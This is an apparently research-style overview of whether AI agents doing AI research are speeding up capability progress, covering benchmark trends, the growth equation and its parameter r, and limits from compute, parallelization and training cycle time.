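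Reinforcement learning caused, or at least coincided with, an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's frontier rose by 14 points a year for models with reasoning, compared with only 6 for those without it. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like this, which may be why progress there did not accelerate. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed a change.

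Anthropic may have gone through the same transition later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued after METR's report came out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's alone. On this account, Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because agents were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why they should be credited with Anthropic's.

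This explanation fits the public data well, including the steady trend for the industry as a whole, but only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training some time after releasing its first reasoning model in February 2025. If it is right, the gains will also run out. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can double that share six times before it reaches 64%. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total training compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's slope had not visibly fallen by October 2026, but the predicted period extends through 2027.

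Changes in the benchmarks, or in how closely developers train for them, could also raise the scores. Most of the tests in AECI are Anthropic's own, and a company may learn to do well on tests it sees every day. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, 1.4 is closer to the truth about the frontier. But if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high and 1.4 is too low. All these benchmarks also test well-specified tasks, so the index would not show whether judgement about what to research had improved more slowly.

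### Did AI-assisted research cause it?

In April, Anthropic's answer was no. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the company credited human research for the gains it could identify. The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called their accounts its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

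By the autumn, Anthropic's position had changed. Cotra notes that in its filing to sell shares to the public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its warning threshold. The threshold is met if progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April because the two concern different periods. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the slope first changed in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main reason progress is still fast. That is plausible, because easy gains from a new training method get used up and better agents could have made up for the loss. But the argument depends on knowing what would have happened without the agents.

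The public evidence that AI capability is rising faster is much stronger than the public evidence for the cause. Anyone can see the change in Epoch's data, but the 80% figure relies on evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

### What would feedback look like in the data?

If the pace of improvement doubled and stayed there, capability would rise along a steeper straight line, whereas feedback would keep making the line steeper. The two look much the same in Anthropic's first year of faster progress and differ in the next. The table assumes that the pace before the speed-up was 15 points a year.

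| What happened | Gain from October 2025 to October 2026 | Gain in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of six points | 21 | 15 |
| A steeper slope that holds | 29 | 29 |
| Feedback | 29 | More than 29, and rising during the year |

Telling the last two rows apart will take several models. If feedback raised the pace from 29 to 40 points a year, the difference after six months would be about five and a half points. One unusually large model can add that much, and Epoch's 90% interval for a new model is often three points either way.

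Timing would also help identify the cause. Mythos Preview cannot have contributed much to its own design, so any feedback from it should appear in models that Anthropic developed after its staff began using it. Fable 5.2 came out seven months after Mythos Preview was announced and scored well above the old trend line. Feedback would explain that score, but so would another large training run. If agents are the cause, other companies' trend lines should also steepen once their own agents become as capable, even if their training methods and model sizes change at different times.

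Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect data on the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, neither of which benchmark scores capture. If efficiency began to improve faster while the number of researchers and the computing for experiments grew at their usual rates, more computing and larger models could not explain the change. A company could also give its newest agents to some research teams a few months before others and compare what the teams discover.

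## When would AI progress keep accelerating by itself?

Research agents could speed up AI progress once and leave it at the new pace, or each generation of agents could make the next arrive sooner. Much of the debate over which would happen is about a single number, r, which compares how fast the research workforce grows with how fast the work gets harder.

### One speed-up or many

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has a fixed number of computers, which can at first run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers improve the software enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers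 need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half months and the third just over one. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, efficiency would keep doubling every two months. On a scale like Epoch's, where each doubling adds about the same number of points, that would be a straight line, and the line would bend upwards only if the doublings came faster and faster.

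Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might initially cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. Whether the doublings then speed up or slow down is a separate question.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues put the same idea into an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is software efficiency, dA/dt is how quickly it is rising, and *E* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

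growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to make up for it. While people do the research, effort can rise only as fast as companies hire them and buy equipment. Once agents do all of it, effort rises with efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many agents. Effort is then *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

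growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Efficiency gains translate exactly into research effort only if every improvement makes agents cheaper to run. If a company instead uses its improvements to train more capable agents, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable".

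### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

For a worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace from better software alone. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take

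4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The table compares this example with two with lower values of r.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months, if r is 1.39 | Months, if r is 1 | Months, if r is 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
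| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 107 |

If r is 0.7, the same nine doublings take almost nine years, and by the end the growth rate has fallen to less than a sixth of its starting value.

Progress that is slowing can still be fast if it starts fast enough. Eth and Davidson also try an r of 0.7, assuming that full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to a year of today's progress from software, hardware and spending combined. A company could therefore gain a lot from automating its research even if progress didn't keep accelerating by itself.

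If we keep adding doublings to the r = 1.39 column, the total time never exceeds about 19 months, so the equation implies infinitely efficient software by then. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the equation stops working, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes an earlier case. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

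Progress could accelerate for a long time without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this neglected class of growth, which is faster than exponential. Ord finds that infinite growth is harder to reach than the economists' models suggest, because the time for one trip around the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure also depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 0.6. If we keep r at 1.39 but set λ to 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about three years. That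 takes 20 doublings, or a millionfold improvement in software, compared with roughly 400-fold in the original example.

On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when agents first take over the research. If that jump made software progress eight times as fast, the 17 months would shrink to about two, which is less time than some single training runs now take.

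### How large is r?

We can also think of r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. We can therefore estimate r from historical data, before any company has automated its research. If efficiency in some field doubled six times while cumulative research effort doubled four times, r was about 1.5.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and Chan and colleagues took their values of λ and β from the averages. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include both clear acceleration and clear fading.

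Estimates for other kinds of software vary even more. Eth and Davidson list central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way to find the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. They also roughly estimate that r is about 4 for algorithms in general, because typical efficiency rose by 28% a year on problems with large datasets while the number of programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7%. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

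Nobody has a good measure of research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. But a count of language-model researchers misses people in computer vision whose ideas also improved language models, and a wider count includes many people who contributed nothing. Missing some researchers affects the estimate of r if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted. In the example with six doublings of efficiency, suppose the field had also relied on older, slower-growing fields, so that the total effort had doubled only three times. Then r would be 2, not 1.5.

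Growth in computing power also distorts the estimates, probably upwards. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The Transformer, for instance, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Crediting all of these gains to researchers makes an estimate too high for a company whose computing power has stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill's rough correction for limited computing power would bring all their central estimates below 1.

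Most estimates of r also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools for agents. Counting them would raise r. These estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of agents a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for several of these problems in turn. They start from an estimate for computer vision by Epoch AI.

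| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training makes agents more capable, not just more numerous | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easier discoveries run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The first correction doubles r, based on estimates of about 1.7 times from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 times from studies of human productivity. The later corrections all multiply r, so without the first one the final figure would be 0.6 and progress would fade. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and about a 60% chance that software progress accelerates after the initial jump. Eth and Davidson's best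 guess with fixed hardware was also a wide range, from about 0.5 to 2.

### How much progress before the limits?

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what software can do on given hardware. Davidson and Houlden ran simulations to estimate how much progress might happen before then. Each simulation begins when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The simulations assume that the company's computing power then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

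They assume that this first step makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A simple formula gives about 15, but they chose a lower median partly because earlier, weaker agents would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. They get this range by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and they suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency about ten-thousandfold, give or take a factor of a hundred. They add another 4 to 10 factors of ten because human learning is far from ideal. For example, people spend little of their lives on relevant study,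 and brain cells communicate slowly. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.

Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. It gives about a 40% chance that three years of progress would happen in four months. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software. If computing power is fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

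Much of this could come from the initial jump. At the median, software progress becomes eight times as fast on the first day. If it stayed at that speed, with r at 1, the company would make eight years of software progress in one year, more than the six it needs. Some simulations in which progress slows after the jump will also exceed six years. Making ten years of progress in one generally requires a larger jump, or acceleration with limits far enough away for it to continue. Davidson and Houlden do not expect thirty years of progress in one without a radically new kind of AI, and they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

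### When people still do some of the work

The condition that r is above 1 applies only once agents do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version that also works for a company where people and agents share it. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour and computing fixed, and multiplies three responses:

- how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises software efficiency
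- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much more efficient software adds to a model's capability

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the responses is above 1. The estimate measures capability in points on the Epoch index. It uses a value of 1 for the first response, because research inputs and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third, it uses Epoch's finding that each 1% increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 0.065 points, and assumes that better algorithms help just as much.

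The second response then has to be about 15% more research effort per point. If one more point gave a company 15% more research effort, its software would eventually become about 15% more efficient, which would make its next model about one point better. That point would again bring 15% more effort, and so on. With less than 15%, each gain would be smaller than the one before it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are to self-sustaining acceleration by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did not make researchers more productive at the time of the earlier model. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, productivity has risen by 9% per point, which is too little for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They think the fourfold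 figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, research would be only 2.1 times as fast under Redwood's formula, a gain of about 5% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would be adding 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

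The threshold is just as uncertain. The calibration assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ho that it rises tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the first response would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the 9% would already be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

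Progress could also speed up and then stall, because agents may improve only part of what makes AI efficient. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing needed falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement to the same process reduces it only to 50.5, so progress stalls unless agents also learn to improve the other process. Some software is also close to its limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

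Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. More efficient software lets companies run more agents, but this does not help with tasks that agents cannot do. Agents have to become more capable to take over those tasks from people. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the weaker of these two kinds of improvement, so a company might have a high r for efficiency and still see progress fade.

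Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow skills could accelerate by themselves if agents got steadily better at tasks whose results can be tested well, while skills such as research taste improved at their old pace. Breakthroughs that depend on taste might then come no faster, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that made it broadly capable.

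Revenue creates a slower feedback loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more computers and data, which make the models better still. With computing growing this way, progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate it alone. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies already benefit from this revenue loop, though investors still fund most of their spending.

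### What AI researchers expect

The people closest to this research mostly take seriously the idea that AI progress could feed itself, but many doubt that it would be explosive. Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 voiced some scepticism about explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned limited computing and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

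These numbers are weak evidence about r, partly because of how the interviewers defined an intelligence explosion. They told participants it would result in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the growth equation, growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, and progress does not accelerate. A researcher could therefore accept the idea of an explosion under this definition and still expect r to be no higher than 1.

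The sample was not random either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published or presented work on related subjects, and 25 agreed to take part. The interviews took place before the jump at Mythos Preview and the large increase in agents' share of research during 2026. Forecasts from the same period were cautious. In a METR pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing, which counts better software as well as more hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

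Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. One former company researcher said the companies were confident because they had seen earlier objections proved false. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being taken for crackpots. Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but Field and colleagues also heard that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have a reason to impress investors.

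## What could slow the loop down?

In the growth equation, research effort rises in proportion to the number of agents a company can run. But agents also need chips for their experiments and, for now, help from people. Some steps take months no matter how many agents there are. If any of these limits holds research back, progress could fade even where r, the return to research effort, looks well above 1.

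### Computing for experiments

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A power company can burn gas instead of coal, but a taxi company with a hundred drivers and ten cars can put only ten taxis on the road at a time.

Suppose ten AI researchers run 100 experiments a month and find one improvement. The company then hires 90 more researchers but buys no chips. If labour can substitute for computing, the larger team might find several improvements a month by planning each experiment better and skipping those likely to fail. If labour and computing are complements, the new researchers mostly wait for a free machine.

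The usual formula, with equal weight on each input, is

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one input replaces the other. σ is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes one like Redwood's, which multiplies a power of labour by a power of computing. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if labour grows and computing does not.

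| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 (mild complements) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top three rows are fairly close together at ten times the labour but far apart at a thousand times. A company at ten times would therefore struggle to tell which row applied to it.

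In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers the case where compute and research labor are mild complements. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress could not accelerate forever, but a company near that limit would still make a year of today's software progress in about 12 days.

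Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If its relative price halves and σ is 2.58, a company minimizing its costs will use six times as much computing per researcher. If σ is near zero, the company will keep the ratio about the same, just as a taxi company wouldn't buy each driver a second car if cars became cheaper.

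They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. But this version treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in any year. Researchers who want to know whether an idea works in the largest models may need bigger experiments as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of nearly frontier size instead of raw computing, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements.

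Both answers came from the same spending pattern, in which computing took a growing share of the companies' costs. If raw computing is what matters, the companies were buying more of it because it was getting cheaper. If frontier-sized experiments are what matters, each one was getting more expensive, because training runs grew faster than computing prices fell. In that case, the companies presumably paid the higher price because hiring more staff could not replace the experiments.

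If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling when computing power is fixed. Progress could then keep accelerating only if new improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

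In separate work, Whitfill and Anson Ho considered the middle case, where σ is 1. They guessed that a leading company spends about two-thirds of its research money on computing and one-third on researchers. In a competitive market, that split implies that 1% more labour raises research effort by only about a third of 1%. If labour grows and computing does not, r therefore falls by two-thirds, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6. Using Redwood's exponent for labour, 0.55, would lower them to about 0.7–1.05 instead, and only the highest would still be above the threshold.

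One reply is that researchers can learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could plausibly improve the method. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, the company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. But Whitfill and Wu show that a one-time gain like this, however large, does not change the condition for an explosion. As the number of agents kept rising, the number of useful experiments would not keep rising unless the agents also kept getting better at extrapolating.

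Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and Forethought argues that this could keep speeding up both experiments and training runs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for algorithms, has already found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can repeat last year's experiment on half the chips. But it will also use the efficiency gain to train a better frontier model, and an experiment that has to keep up with that model needs as many chips as before.

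Reducing the computing that experiments need therefore helps only if small experiments remain informative, which is disputed. In one discouraging case, Anthropic tried to move an agent's discovery into its production training system, and the gain nearly vanished. But some progress needs few experiments or none. For example, a programmer can often show, without training a model, that faster code gives the same output. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would be much better evidence than old accounts and job advertisements.

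Agents also need the same chips as the experiments they design. Cunningham and colleagues list running agents, testing ideas and training the next model as separate uses of computing, and a shortage in any of them could weaken the loop. A company that used all its chips to run agents would have many agents but no chips left to test their ideas.

### Tasks that agents cannot do

By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the original work at their original pace, research can become at most ten times as fast. But if agents take over half of the remaining human work each year, that limit rises to 20 times after one year and 40 times after two.

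*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this shrinkage in its model of the feedback loop, where each 1% improvement in AI technology cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. If μ is 1, doubling the level of technology halves that share. If μ is 0.2, a doubling cuts it by only about 13%, and halving it takes five doublings. Chan and colleagues write that there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they will hold back the rest. The human share of research at Anthropic fell quickly during 2026, though companies hand over the easiest work first.

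*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) examines what happens when agents take over research on hardware and other technologies as well as software. In its model, discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better algorithms help to design better chips, and better chips run more agents. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second, slower loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so software could contribute to an explosion even if it were too weak to cause one alone.

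The conditions for explosive growth in the basic model are surprisingly easy to meet. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain account of the same research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and 13% is enough for explosive growth. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those in other sectors. Automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In one simulation, agents do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years.

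But the 13% figure leaves out the bottleneck, because it comes from a formula in which total output can keep growing even if output from the tasks that only people can do hardly grows. If those tasks are complements to the rest, extra AI workers crowd into the work they can do, each adds less than the one before, and the additional growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, but they reply that explosive growth remains possible if agents take over new tasks fast enough. Nobody knows whether agents will, and even in the model an explosion could take many decades near the threshold.

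Adding hardware to the loop would also relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments, but not quickly. Factories and data centres take time to build, and Ord notes that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, could take decades.

### Work that cannot be done all at once

More researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different things at the same time and then combine the results. Two teams that independently write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. The growth equation allows for some duplication through its exponent λ, but it still assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion.

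In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the limit depends partly on their tools.

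AI research has steps like this too. Each stage of a training run starts from the numbers the previous stage produced, so the stages cannot run at the same time. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening a single long experiment takes something else, such as faster chips. A company also cannot avoid the problem by trying every possible model. If a model had ten trillion adjustable numbers and each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light could not cross a store of them all within the age of the universe.

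Suppose a company has tools that let at most 10,000 agents work together usefully. A million agents would make no faster progress than 10,000 until the company had better tools. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology; one example is software that coordinates teams of agents. If the tools improve as fast as the number of agents grows, the limit never matters and r determines the outcome as before. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate.

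Agents should be easier to organise than people. New copies start with everything the original knew, don't need years of training and can read each other's experiment logs. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many researchers can work together, though not necessarily without limit. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Anthropic's nine agents soon converged on a few approaches unless the researchers gave them different starting ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

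Better training might eventually make a team of agents more varied than a human team, and more intelligent agents would help even if their number stayed the same. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that we cannot predict when from past growth rates. To measure the limit on what adding agents can achieve, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. If 1,000 agents did little better than 100, researchers could test whether better coordination software raised the limit.

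### The time each round takes

A new model cannot help build its successor until it exists. Someone first has to think of the improvements, test them and train the model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. The growth equation leaves out this delay, so in the equation every gain is immediately available for finding the next one.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a very fast version of the loop in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do the work that keeps computers getting faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

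Now suppose that every round takes three months, however fast the researchers think, because training a new model takes that long. Only 16 rounds fit into four years. The table shows the total number of doublings over time in Solomonoff's series and in two versions of this scenario, one where every round brings a single doubling and one where each round brings one more doubling than the last.

| Time since the start | Solomonoff's series | Three-month rounds, one doubling each | Three-month rounds, one more doubling each time |
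|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 years | 1 | 8 | 36 |
| 3 years | 2 | 12 | 78 |
| 3 years 9 months | 4 | 15 | 120 |
| 4 years | Infinitely many | 16 | 136 |

Capability in the last column grows faster than exponentially but is finite on every date. It stays far ahead of Solomonoff's series until just before the end, so growth can be fast without ever becoming infinite. By the sixteenth round, capability doubles about every six days, although the round still takes three months.

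Ord proves that a vertical line requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up without limit. Even enormous improvements cannot make up for rounds that stay too long. The rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. If the first round took two years and later ones took a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on, the first 83 rounds would take ten years, and the total would keep growing past any limit.

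The speed of the loop depends on how short each round can get. Improvements to an agent's harness can take seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently last three months or more. Developers can work around this by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, or by making training efficient enough to reach a given level of capability sooner, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

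A minimum generation time would rule out the vertical line and also limit the pace. If each round doubled software efficiency and took at least three months, efficiency could rise at most 16-fold in a year. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for recent progress, it rises about sixfold in a year. Exceeding the 16-fold limit would require larger gains in each round.

Ord thinks it plausible that research agents will shorten the rounds of improvement to some minimum length, with growth accelerating along the way. Progress would then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off as improvements ran out. The fast period could still be dangerous. Even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would have to absorb a decade of AI progress each year.

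This also weakens the evidence from r. An estimate of r above 1 describes the returns to research over a past period, and Ord shows that no such measurement can establish whether growth will approach a vertical asymptote. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Lossy self-improvement

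The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects many smaller losses to slow the loop. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 post on Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but disputes that the loop will keep amplifying itself without losing efficiency. He predicts that, in retrospect, progress will look closer to a straight line.

Much of the loss occurs because agents can optimise only narrow targets. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt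 to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement but never changed the work of a PhD student in the field.

The results on post-training exams fit this fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol fell far behind the developer on open-ended requests, even though it could target one exam at a time and so avoid what Lambert describes as the hardest part of the job.

Supervision causes further losses. A researcher can get a lot more done with three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and very few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects agents that give each other tasks to run into the same problem, because similar models propose similar ideas. Trammell makes a similar argument but thinks better tools can raise the limit.

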